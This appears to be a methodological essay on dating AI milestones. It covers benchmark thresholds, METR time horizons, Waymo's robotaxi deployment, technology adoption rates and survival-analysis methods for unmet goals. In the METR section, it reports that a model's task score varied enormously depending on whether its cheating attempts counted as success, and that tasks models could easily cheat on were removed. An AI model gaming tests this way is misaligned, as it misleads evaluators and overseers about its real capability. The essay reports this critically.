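These objections don't seem to have been invented after the fact. Hofstadter's was on record eight years before the result, and in 2013 Charles Ortiz and others had proposed a further task, in which the system must explain each choice. In 2022 Kocijan and colleagues reported that models that chose the right answer often couldn't give or even pick the right explanation. The schemas were a poor proxy for common sense, so the date for passing the test stands, and common sense is treated as a separate milestone. The 2022 finding covered only the systems of its time, so a new test is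 needed to tell whether today's much stronger models have reached that milestone.

### Turning a stricter threshold into years

People who disagree about a threshold often talk as though they disagree about the whole history. It helps to convert the disagreement into time:

delay = gap between the thresholds ÷ rate of progress

If a system scores 80% and scores are rising by five points a year, someone who requires 90% will date the achievement two years later than someone who accepts 80%. This estimate assumes that the gap and the rate are measured on the same scale and that the rate stays roughly constant over the gap.

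The choice of scale matters most near the top of a test. ImageNet error fell from 15.3% in 2012 to 4.5% in 2015, or 3.6 points a year. If the threshold is half the trained human error, about 2.55%, the error has another 1.95 points to fall, and the formula predicts a delay of about half a year, to 2016. But the error can't keep falling by 3.6 points a year, because it would soon be negative.

Extrapolating from how fast the error halves works better. From 2012 to 2015 the error halved about once every 1.7 years. At that rate, going from 4.5% to 2.55%, or 0.82 of a halving, would take 1.4 years, which gives a date of 2017. The independent project that used this threshold also dated the crossing to 2017. This is only one case, but it is a good reason to measure progress near a ceiling by the share of remaining errors that disappears each year.

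### METR's time horizons

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to do it. It tests models on software tasks of many lengths and fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%. Its 80% horizon is defined the same way and is shorter.

If horizons double at a steady pace, the wait between the two levels of reliability is:

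delay = doubling time × log<sub>2</sub>(50% horizon ÷ 80% horizon)

The logarithm is the number of doublings needed to get from the shorter length to the longer one. Multiplying it by the doubling time converts it to days or months.

For GPT-5, released in August 2025, METR's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, recorded at the time. The ratio is 137 ÷ 25 = 5.48, and log<sub>2</sub>(5.48) = 2.45. METR (2026) gives several doubling times for the same set of tasks, depending on where the trend starts:

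| Trend measured since | Doubling time | Delay from 50% to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 480 days (16 months) |
| 2023 | 165 days | 406 days (13 months) |
| 2024 | 109 days | 267 days (9 months) |

Past models provide a rough check. GPT-5 was the first model with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. The first model with a 50% horizon of 25 minutes came after GPT-4o (about 9 minutes, May 2024) and no later than Claude 3.7 Sonnet (56 minutes, February 2025). The actual delay between the two milestones was therefore between about 6 and 15 months, which fits the lower two rows better than the top one.

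METR's newest results, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, came out on 20 November 2026. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length doubles every 3.6 months. If the ratio is still what it was for GPT-5, the delay is:

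3.6 months × 2.45 = 8.8 months

On the same assumption, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has an 80% horizon of about 7 hours. METR has found that the 50% and 80% trends are very similar, which supports using an old ratio. A published 80% figure for the new model would still be better.

Higher standards of reliability take much longer to meet. METR fits a logistic curve, which puts the 99% horizon 3.3 times as many doublings of task length below the 50% horizon as the 80% horizon is (ln 99 ÷ ln 4). GPT-5's 99% horizon would then be about 30 seconds. At 165 days per doubling, the 99% horizon would take 3.7 years to reach 2 hours 17 minutes, GPT-5's 50% horizon. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. The 3.7 years is an extrapolation from the shape of the curve, but it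 shows why someone who needs near-perfect reliability can reasonably give a date years later than someone who accepts 50%.

### Where the formula can go wrong

The formula treats every doubling as equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The 13-month estimate may be too short because GPT-5's 80% horizon still had nearly all of the harder range to cover, while the doubling time since 2023 partly reflects progress through the easier range.

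Errors in timing the human workers affect the models' horizons more than their doubling times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47% but changes doubling times by less than 10%. If both horizons of a model rise by the same percentage, their ratio stays the same, and so does the delay.

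Mixing results from two versions of the test affects the estimated delay. In January 2026 METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, and GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214. A compiler who compared the 214 minutes from the new set with the 25 minutes from the old one would get 3.1 doublings and, at 165 days per doubling, overstate the delay by about three and a half months.

The measurement itself is imprecise for the most capable models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, or 15 months of progress at METR's more recent doubling time of about 129 days, which Metavert reports. This is longer than the delay between reaching a given horizon at 50% reliability and reaching it at 80%. The Decoder notes that only five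 of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, and METR called measurements beyond that length unreliable. The newest version of the task set adds much longer tasks.

How cheating is treated can matter even more. METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), the horizon was 11.3 hours if attempts that involved cheating counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. The difference is at least 4.6 doublings, or 19 months at the 129-day rate. If a milestone requires a model to do the work, cheating should count as failure.

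### How far to trust parity dates

A parity date has the great advantage that other people can check it. Fithian and ErnestScribbler could dispute METR's estimates because METR publishes its data, whereas nobody can now test the 1954 translation program on new Russian text. A score also has a publication date, often known to the day, but that is when people learned of the ability, and the system may have had it for a while. METR acknowledges that there can be a significant gap between starting a measurement and publishing it. The gap hardly matters when the time between posing a milestone and achieving it is counted in years, but it can be a large part of the total for a benchmark that models pass within months.

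Critics of parity point out that a model may have seen the questions. The Winograd sentences were on the web for years before the 2019 models learned from web text. Private questions are the best defence, and Davis has kept 60 unpublished schemas in reserve since 2015. Another check is to write new questions of the same kind. The models in *ConceptARC at Scale* did notably worse on a new and larger version of the test than on the original. That could mean that the models had already seen the old puzzles or that the new ones are harder. Testing people on the new puzzles would help to tell which.

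Tests also contain mistakes. When METR revised its task set in 2026, it removed 15 tasks and changed 53, mostly because descriptions were confusing, scoring was wrong or models could easily cheat. Open tests get corrected, but this helps only if somebody recomputes the old scores. METR recomputed scores for 14 of its 33 models. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, partly because the new tasks differed in difficulty.

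The most serious objection is that tests are narrow, because better questions of the same kind won't fix that. METR's tasks are self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check, and METR found that models do much worse when people judge the work as a whole. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

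Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that METR-style horizons at 80% success are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on work inside the company. The internal horizon would need five doublings to reach that length, which would take about 18 months at the latest pace, or longer if it is growing more slowly, as Naam argues. The comparison is rough because Naam estimated the METR-style horizons from Epoch's index, and some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone.

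Parity with people on a narrow test can be a good guide to a narrow milestone. AI passed people at naming ImageNet photographs in 2015, regardless of how well it could read a hospital scan. The date becomes misleading when someone relabels such a result as "vision" or "common sense". A compiler can prevent this by putting the test's name in the milestone and recording the version, the metric and the human baseline beside the date. If the milestone is a broader skill, the compiler enters the parity date as the earliest plausible year, and looks for a second test, with questions the system cannot have seen, before treating the date as more than that.

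## Dating achievement by reliable use in the world

A system can beat people on a test years before anyone can rely on it, so deployment usually gives the latest of the possible achievement dates. It is also the hardest date to determine, because use spreads gradually and whoever compiles the dates has to decide how much use counts as achievement.

### What a deployment standard has to fix

A deployment standard has to fix the scale of use, the place, the reliability, the human help that remains and the price. For a driverless taxi service, it might look like this:

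| What to fix | Example | What might count otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 100,000 paid rides a week | A trial with 50 invited riders |
| Place | All public roads in ten large cities, including freeways | The quietest suburb the makers can find |
| Reliability | Fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on the same roads, for 12 months running | One lucky month |
| Human help | At most one request for remote advice per 10,000 miles | Staff in a control room handling every difficult junction |
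| Price | No more than a taxi with a driver | Free rides that cost the company $100 each |

Another compiler could reasonably choose other figures. The reliability figure works like the threshold on a test, except that ordinary customers supply the questions. Without the 12-month requirement, a service that started well and then closed would leave a permanent achievement date for something nobody can use.

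### How much use counts as widespread

*How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?* (Gross, Hanna and colleagues, 2018) dates 13 technologies by a single rule. The measured period begins at invention, the first laboratory test of a prototype anywhere in the world. Market introduction is when customers could first buy the product or, for power stations, when the first commercial unit supplied the grid. The period ends when the number in use, or the installed capacity, first reached 20% of its peak in a leading market.

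| Technology | Market | First laboratory test | Market introduction | 20% of peak | Years in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCD television | World | 1988 | 1993 | 2008 | 20 |
| Cash machine | UK | 1964 | 1971 | 1986 | 22 |
| LED bulb | UK | 1992 | 2002 | Not by 2016 | More than 24 |
| Video recorder | UK | 1956 | 1975 | 1983 | 27 |
| Lithium-ion battery | World | 1979 | 1991 | 2006 | 27 |
| Mobile phone | US | 1970 | 1983 | 1999 | 29 |
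| Compact fluorescent bulb | UK | 1976 | 1981 | 2008 | 32 |
| Nuclear power | France | 1941 | 1959 | 1980 | 39 |
| Wind power | Denmark | 1957 | 1979 | 1997 | 40 |
| Cathode-ray television | US | 1912 | 1938 | 1956 | 44 |
| Combined-cycle gas turbine | UK | 1949 | 1990 | 1995 | 46 |
| Solar power | Germany | 1954 | 1991 | 2009 | 55 |
| Car | US | 1885 | 1908 | 1954 | 69 |

The median time for a technology to reach the market and then spread was 32 years, with a median of 18 years for each phase. But the overall median counts the LED bulb as taking 24 years, although Gross and colleagues acknowledge that it had not reached their threshold. In 2016 LEDs made up only 0.6% of the bulbs in British homes. Depending on how long LEDs eventually take to reach the threshold, the correct median is between 32 and 39 years.

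Earlier researchers had set the threshold for widespread use anywhere from 1% to 50% of a market. They also measured the percentage against different totals. Some used the technology's own eventual market, while Vaclav Smil, a historian of energy, required a new fuel to supply 25% of the world's energy. Gross and colleagues chose 20% of the technology's own peak, partly because no single way of generating electricity is likely to supply all electricity. They said that there was no right answer.

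The choice of threshold can change the date of achievement by many years. Another cited study found that new energy sources grew by about 25% a year in their early decades. At that rate, use takes about 18 years to grow from 1% of a market to 50%, and longer if growth slows.

The interval also depends on the start date. For solar power, the count starts with a silicon cell that Bell Laboratories made in 1954, which gives 55 years. Scientists had known since the late 1870s that light could produce electricity in selenium, and counting from that discovery would give about 130 years, close to the 136 on Davidson's list.

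Gross and colleagues admit that their rule makes the threshold too low and the duration too short when a product is still spreading, because it uses the current number in place of the unknown peak. For example, Americans had 258 million household vehicles in 2014, the highest number up to then, and had passed a fifth of that by 1954. Someone applying the rule in 1954, when there were 53 million, would have put the threshold at fewer than 11 million and given a much earlier date.

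The flaw can be severe for a young AI product. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, now gives more than 500,000 rides a week. It passed 20% of that, 100,000, in August 2024, so the rule, applied mechanically to rides, would date the widespread use of driverless taxis to that month. If Waymo later gives five million rides a week, the threshold will rise to a million, which it hasn't reached yet. A fixed number or a share of all taxi rides is a safer threshold for a product that is still growing.

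### Self-driving cars from proposal to public service

In 1939, General Motors' Futurama exhibit at the New York World's Fair included a model of automated highways that would keep cars in lane and at a safe distance. That goal differed from today's because the road would have handled much of the driving. In an essay usually dated to 1969, John McCarthy described a car that would take passengers to a destination they typed in. A computer would drive it on ordinary streets, using a television camera with roughly a driver's view. Under the rule for posing dates, McCarthy's essay is the better starting point because it describes recognisably the same task as today's and outlines a method.

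By 1987 the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns had a van that could steer itself along an empty stretch of autobahn. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, remembers a talk that year about a self-driving car on a freeway outside Munich. In 1995 one of Dickmanns's later cars, with a person at the wheel throughout, drove about 1,600 km from Munich to Denmark and back and handled roughly 95% of the distance without intervention.

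DARPA, the US military's research agency, then organised three races for cars with nobody aboard. In 2004 no entrant finished the desert course, and the best covered just over seven of its 142 miles. Five cars finished a similar course in 2005. In the Urban Challenge of 2007, six cars completed a course on a disused air base, where they had to obey traffic rules among other moving cars. DARPA still chose the site and kept the public out.

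Google began its own self-driving car project in 2009. Brooks rode in one of its cars in 2012, out onto a freeway and back to the office. In October 2015 Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode alone through Austin in a Google prototype without a steering wheel. The project became Waymo, which opened driverless rides to the general public in some suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020.

A first service can also shut down. Cruise, owned by General Motors, ran a regular service in central San Francisco that anyone could join through an app. General Motors suspended it in late 2023, after a Cruise car dragged a person whom another car had just hit, and closed the company the following year. Cruise had also acknowledged that people intervened in its cars' driving a few percent of the time. Anyone who had dated the milestone to Cruise's service would have needed to reconsider that date.

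### Where Waymo stood in late 2026

*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports 15 US cities with a Waymo service. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports 13 operating areas, five of which had freeway driving. The numbers may differ because one area can cover several cities, so a standard that mentions cities should list them.

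Waymo began offering freeway trips to passengers in California in November 2025, 38 years after the talk on Dickmanns's van. It stopped the trips nationwide in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, and gradually resumed them from late July. On November 5 three cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to get past police cars that were slowing the traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo paused freeway rides everywhere else.

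According to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), the ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo says the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries. Each period of freeway service lasted less than seven months, so a compiler who requires 12 months of continuous operation has no achievement date for driverless freeway rides.

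TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports on an independent study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Over the roughly 50 million miles in the study, Waymo had about 64 crashes where human drivers would have had about 203, a difference far too large to be chance.

The advantage varies by city. *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports a reduction of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, says in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so miles from earlier years may not be representative of the cars now on the road.

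### How much human help remains

Waymo's cars have no driver, but people still help them. Brooks's *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* describes three groups: customer agents who talk to passengers, remote staff who can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light or turn the other way, and gig workers who do jobs such as closing a door left open. Waymo told Congress that remote staff have never driven its robotaxis on US roads, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

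It is harder to establish how often the cars need help. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, writes that remote intervention "is believed to be every few miles". The best public figures come from California's regulator, which recorded 161,824 stops for remote assistance from July to September 2026. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, calculates a rate of 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles, or about one every 200 miles.

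Hubbard also gives the rate as about four stops per 100 rides, which averaged 4.25 miles each. But the cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger. If they need help equally often with and without passengers, about one ride in 50 includes such a stop.

The two estimates may measure different things, since remote staff could answer a car's request quickly without the regulator recording a stop. Staffing figures in Waymo (2026) allow a rough check. In February, about 70 remote assistance staff were on duty at any time, for 3,000 vehicles driving four million miles a week. If there had been a request every three miles, staff working without breaks could have spent an average of only about 32 seconds on each. Requests every few miles are therefore possible only if most are very brief.

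More disclosure would settle this, but Senator Markey's office (2026) investigated remote assistance at several companies and complained of "a stunning lack of transparency". A compiler can still write a limit on assistance requests into the standard. Waymo's recorded rate in California would have to fall by a factor of about 50 to meet the example limit of one request per 10,000 miles.

### The duration under each standard

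The durations below run from McCarthy's essay of 1969. Starting from Futurama would add 30 years to each.

| Standard | First met | Years |
|---|---|---|
| A car steers itself on a freeway, with a person ready to take over | Dickmanns, by 1987 | 18 |
| A car with nobody aboard handles traffic on a closed course | Urban Challenge, 2007 | 38 |
| A passenger rides alone on public streets | Austin, 2015 | 46 |
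| Any member of the public can order a driverless ride in one area | Phoenix suburbs, 2020 | 51 |
| An independent study finds fewer crashes than with human drivers | 2026 | 57 |
| Public driverless rides, freeways included, run for 12 months without a break | Not yet | More than 57 |
| Driverless taxis serve 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not yet | More than 57 |
| A public service runs without routine remote advice | Not yet | More than 57 |

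The first three rows are demonstrations. The crash study is closest to benchmark parity, although roads are not a fixed test. It covers miles driven before 2026, so the cars may have passed human drivers earlier. The last three rows are censored durations.

The 2020 service partly meets the definition of robust deployment, since ordinary people could use it, but only in a few suburbs. Today's service on city streets comes closer. I would record 2020 as the date for "public driverless rides in a limited area, with remote advice allowed" and list "drives anywhere a competent person can" as unmet. An entry that says only "self-driving cars" could mean either milestone, and their dates could easily end up decades apart.

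### Brooks's time scales

Brooks thinks that people make bad predictions because they confuse four processes that run at different speeds:

| Process | Typical length, according to Brooks |
|---|---|
| A new research idea becomes a solid laboratory demonstration | 10 to 20 years, sometimes much longer |
| Publicity takes an idea from obscurity to the daily business press | Often very short |
| A well-engineered product reaches mass use | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware |
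| A technology reshapes the economy | Over 50 years of continuous use at scale |

Driving fits this pattern well. The Dickmanns van came 18 years after McCarthy's essay, and another 33 years passed before the public could get driverless rides in even one area. But Brooks bases the time scales on experience and a few examples, such as Unix and neural networks, rather than a systematic sample.

Nearly all the technologies that Gross and colleagues dated are hardware, and nine of the 12 that reached 20% of peak use did so within 20 years of market introduction. This suggests that Brooks's figure for hardware is too long as a general rule. But Brooks may have a higher threshold in mind, since that is well short of everyone having the technology. The sample also contains only technologies that succeeded, which probably makes adoption look faster than it is.

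### When "self-driving" changes its meaning

According to Brooks, "self-driving car" used to mean a car that could operate with no driver aboard and no remote person controlling it. People imagined owning one. The term now usually means a taxi service in which remote staff can advise the car. Brooks lists 20 predictions about self-driving that industry executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and Brooks judged that none of them had come true.

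The change of meaning also affects Brooks's own record. On 1 January 2018 he predicted that before 2032 no major US city would have a driverless taxi service that let riders freely choose their pick-up and drop-off points. By January 2025 he accepted that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like this". But he didn't count the prediction as wrong, because people were helping the cars and the pick-up and drop-off points were less flexible than an ordinary taxi's.

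The two questions for telling a moved goalpost from a poor proxy support different conclusions here. Brooks describes the ban on remote help as implicit in what "self-driving" meant in 2018, which is weaker than having written it down. The 2021 revision of the engineering standard that defines levels of automation also distinguishes remote advice from remote driving. But Brooks can name a specific test that Waymo still fails, which is running the service without remote staff. The compiler should therefore keep the date for the service people can use, note the objection, and list driving without remote help as a separate milestone.

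In mid-2026 Brooks judged seven dated predictions before their deadlines and counted most as correct. One was that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. He relaxed the condition to allow remote help, which made the prediction easier to prove wrong. Waymo had been in five cities in 2025, and Brooks expected it to reach ten in 2026. He argued that it could not then go from ten cities to 50 in 2027.

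The conclusion is still likely, but the argument for it has weakened within months. If Paoletto's count of 15 cities is right, 50 is just over three times the current number, though some of the 15 may be too small to qualify.

Brooks also judged two of his robot predictions before their deadline. He had predicted that robots able to help elderly people with several physical tasks, and robots that carry a parcel from the van into the house, would not be in use before 2028. In mid-2026 he saw no convincing demonstration of either. That makes deployment by the end of 2027 very unlikely, but a set of durations should record what has happened, so the compiler should enter these goals as unmet as of the date they were last checked.

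### Whether deployment measures AI or everything else

Deployment also depends on law, cost and demand, so a critic could object that it is a bad measure of what AI can do. The history of older technologies supports this objection well. Manufacturers sold large combined-cycle gas turbines in Japan and France in 1970, but European rules restricted burning gas for electricity from 1975 to 1990. Once British companies could build the turbines, they took only five years to reach 20% of their peak. Gross and colleagues attribute much of the car's 69 years to growth in population and incomes, since most households had to become richer before they could buy one.

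Waymo's California figures show the same problem over a few months. Hubbard reports that rides fell by 3% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while collisions fell from 291 to 201, even though the cars drove 18% further. The freeway pause and weak summer demand are likelier reasons for the fall in rides than the slight decline in the technology that ride numbers alone would suggest.

The best reply is that some failures appear only in use. On 20 December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes requested confirmation from a person. In an explanation quoted by Brooks, Waymo says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived at once that some were answered late. Stationary cars blocked junctions. The same system had worked in smaller power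 cuts, and a single car's request on a test track would probably have been answered immediately. The problem appeared only when there were hundreds of cars and too few people to answer their requests.

Other failures were found in service. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises an investigation that found robotaxis disrupting emergency responses and having close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. Good performance can be just as hard to detect without deployment. The crash study counted 64 crashes over tens of millions of miles, far more driving than any demonstration could provide.

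The critic is right about the gas turbines, and the reply is right about the power cut. The compiler can separate such cases by asking what has to change before use can spread. Before 1990, the obstacle to gas turbines in Britain was a rule, so engineers didn't have to improve the turbine. Waymo's freeway ban is also a legal restriction, but the state won't lift it until Waymo makes its cars handle construction zones, so the compiler should count that delay as evidence about capability. When only law or demand holds a system back, the compiler should use the earlier date for capability, provided that someone has tested the system under conditions close to ordinary use.

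Some goals include cost, as Davidson's definition of AGI does. A robotaxi that drove perfectly but needed more paid staff than an ordinary taxi would fail a comparable standard for driving. If the goal includes a price, the compiler should not count it as achieved until the system meets that price. If the goal mentions only the task, a high price may delay deployment without changing the capability date.

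## Turning uncertain dates into a set of durations

Few goals have exact years for both when they were posed and when they were achieved. Often a date is known only as a range, such as 1962 to 1968 for when someone first posed protein structure prediction, or as a one-sided limit, such as "no earlier than 2015". Other goals have not been achieved. A set of durations can include all of these without anyone guessing a year.

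### Ranges and limits

Each date needs an earliest and a latest year, the dating rule, and the source behind each end of the range. For an unmet goal, the compiler also records when someone last checked. The bounds on the duration follow from the ranges:

shortest duration = earliest achievement date − latest posing date

longest duration = latest achievement date − earliest posing date

For chess, a compiler might accept either Shannon's 1950 plan or the 1957 prediction as the start, and place the year when programs became stronger than any human between 2004 and 2008. The duration is then at least 2004 − 1957 = 47 years and at most 2008 − 1950 = 58 years. The 11-year spread is the sum of the seven years of uncertainty about the start and the four about the end.

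Charniga, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases*, advise against using midpoints to estimate delays such as the time from infection to first symptoms, because doing so may bias the estimate. They also warn against allowing for uncertainty in only one date when both are uncertain. Another problem with midpoints is that later readers can't tell there was any doubt.

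Grace's page on Go is a good model for one-sided limits:

| Stage | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First program to beginner level | 1968 | Before 1987 | Under 19 |
| Beginner to superhuman level | Before 1987 | 2017 | Over 30 |
| Progress beyond superhuman level | 2017 | After 2020 | Over 3 |

"Before 1987" sets a maximum for the first stage and a minimum for the second. According to the page, the date is so loose because it comes from informed guesses by the Go programmer David Fotland and a Go wiki, and because early programs rarely played in the tournaments that would have given them ratings. The last limit is easy to omit, and Grace's own summary gives that stage as "3 years" instead of "over 3 years".

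The page supports 2017 with more than one match. AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May, and a version released that October won 89 of 100 games against the May version. Even if the May version was lucky and would normally have won only slightly more than 11% of its games against Ke, the October version should have won more than half of its games against him, so the year would still be 2017.

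### Six goals under three standards

Under the rule given earlier, each posing date in the table below is the date of the earliest qualifying public document. For chess and protein structure, either of two documents could reasonably set this date. Each cell in the last three columns gives the achievement date, then the duration in years.

| Goal | Posed | Demonstration | Benchmark parity | Robust deployment |
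|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best human at chess | 1950–57 | 1997: 40–47 | 2004–08: 47–58 | 2006–08: 49–58 |
| Prove an important new theorem | 1957 | 1996: 39 | 2026: 69 | Unmet: over 69 |
| Earn a gold-medal score at the Olympiad | 2019 | 2025: 6 | 2025: 6 | 2026: 7 |
| Predict protein structure | 1962–68 | 2020: 52–58 | 2020: 52–58 | 2021: 53–59 |
| Solve Winograd schemas | 2011 | 2019: 8 | 2019–22: 8–11 | 2020–26: 9–15 |
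| Drive a car | 1969 | 2015: 46 | 2020–26: 51–57 | Unmet: over 57 |

Several entries depend on judgement. There is no fixed test for important theorems, so the parity date is the date of the unit distance result, which an expert judged worthy of a leading journal. Deployment is listed as unmet because models' success is still too uneven. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes a test called First Proof, in which models solved over half of a set of research problems, with varying levels of autonomy. A compiler who considers that reliable enough would enter 2026 as the deployment date.

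The Olympiad's deployment date is provisional. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports the first perfect score by an AI, but the company entered its own model. An investor, Deedy Das, provided better evidence of ordinary use by giving the 2026 problems to four leading models, though this was only one person's trial on six problems. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) reports that, by his account, all four scored 42 out of 42.

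For protein structure, deployment dates from 2021, when DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's code and a public database of predictions. Nobody seems to have recorded when a product for ordinary users could first solve Winograd schemas reliably. It must have been after the November 2019 research result, and today's chatbots can do it, so the entry is a range. The range for driving parity starts when Waymo opened its driverless service to the public and ends with the 2026 crash study.

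The median of six durations is halfway between the third and fourth longest. The median time from posing to demonstration is 39.5 years if every duration takes its shortest value and 42.5 years if every duration takes its longest. The median time from posing to parity is between 49 and 57.5 years, so requiring parity instead of demonstration adds roughly 10 to 15 years.

Both medians would be higher without the Olympiad and the Winograd schemas, each defined by a test. The demonstration median for the other four goals is between 43 and 46.5 years. None of these figures is a base rate for AI in general, because six well-documented goals, mostly famous successes, are not a fair sample of what researchers have attempted.

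### Goals that nobody has achieved yet

The deployment column has two censored durations, one already at 57 years and the other at 69. If a compiler drops them and takes the longest value for each of the others, the remaining durations are 7, 15, 58 and 59 years, and their median is 36.5. That is shorter than the 42.5 years to demonstration, although none of the six goals reached deployment before demonstration. Dropping the censored durations lowered the median because they are two of the slowest cases.

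Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends before every patient has relapsed or died. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, explain the usual solution, the Kaplan–Meier estimate. Each case counts for as long as someone has observed it, even if the outcome is still unknown. For AI goals, the compiler puts the durations in order and, at each length where a goal was achieved, calculates:

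share still unmet = previous share × (1 − goals achieved at that length ÷ goals still under observation)

A censored goal stays in the second number until its duration so far runs out, and then leaves without lowering the share. With the longest values for deployment, the calculation looks like this:

| Years since posing | Goals under observation | What happens | Share still unmet |
|---|---|---|---|
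| 7 | 6 | Olympiad achieved | 5/6 = 83% |
| 15 | 5 | Winograd schemas achieved | 83% × 4/5 = 67% |
| 57 | 4 | Driving leaves, unmet | 67% |
| 58 | 3 | Chess achieved | 67% × 2/3 = 44% |
| 59 | 2 | Protein structure achieved | 44% × 1/2 = 22% |
| 69 | 1 | Theorem leaves, unmet | 22% |

The share first drops below half at 58 years, so that is the median, compared with 36.5 when the compiler dropped the unmet goals. With the shortest values, the share stays at exactly half from 49 to 53 years, so the median is by convention the midpoint, 51. The median time to deployment is therefore between 51 and 58 years. When a set contains censored durations, a mixture of short and long values can give a median outside the two extremes, so the compiler should try several combinations, though none falls outside in this case.

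The end of the curve is not very reliable, because the fall from 44% to 22% depends on one of the last two goals. Clark and colleagues suggest ending such plots early, when few cases remain.

The method also assumes that the cases are independent and that censoring is unrelated to how much longer a case will last. Neither is quite true of AI goals. The Winograd, Olympiad and unit distance results all relied on language models, so one technical advance led to several of the achievements. And if people now pose easier goals than they used to, a recent unmet goal is likely to be achieved sooner than an older goal was at the same age. The curve would then overestimate how long the newer goals will take.

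Kaplan–Meier cannot correct for goals that never entered the set. Charniga and colleagues give an example from early 2020, when researchers could study the incubation period of COVID-19 only in people who had already fallen ill, so infected people with long incubation periods were missing from the data. The average was 3.49 days without a correction and 4.69 with one, enough to change the recommended quarantine from 10 days to 14. Collecting AI goals by searching for successes similarly misses goals that take a long time to achieve, and it also misses those that people abandoned and forgot.

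### When the end date is only a range

Kaplan–Meier needs to know which goals were still unmet at each step. If a goal took somewhere between 4 and 11 years, the compiler can't put it in order. The statistician Bruce Turnbull devised a method for such cases, and Rocke (2025), in *Interval and Double Censoring*, works through examples with patients. One of them, restated for six goals, has these limits:

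| Goal | Took more than | Took at most |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 years | 5 years |
| B | 0 years | 7 years |
| C | 0 years | 8 years |
| D | 4 years | 11 years |
| E | 5 years | 11 years |
| F | 6 years | 10 years |

The compiler first looks for stretches that begin at some goal's lower limit and end at some goal's upper limit, with no other limit in between. There are two, from 4 to 5 years and from 6 to 7. The best-fitting curve falls only within these stretches.

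Goal A fits only the 4–5 stretch, while E and F fit only the 6–7 stretch. B, C and D fit both, so the method divides each of them in proportion to the overall probability of each stretch. If *p* is the probability of 4–5 years, A contributes 1 and the three flexible goals contribute *p* each:

*p* = (1 + 3*p*) ÷ 6, so *p* = 1/3

A third of the goals therefore took 4 to 5 years and two thirds took 6 to 7. Rocke's software reaches the same answer by starting with an even split and recalculating 20 times. The median is between 6 and 7 years, and the data can't narrow it further.

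Turnbull's method is worth the effort when there are hundreds of goals, but with six it is simpler to repeat the Kaplan–Meier calculation with different dates. This also shows readers which uncertainty affects the result most.

### The conjecture study

Mathematical conjectures are the largest set of goals to which anyone has applied these methods. In 2014 AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when each was proposed and, where possible, when it was resolved. In 2020 it updated those whose status had changed. Bergal then computed a Kaplan–Meier estimate and found that an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fitted it closely, which the study's headline rounds to about 100.

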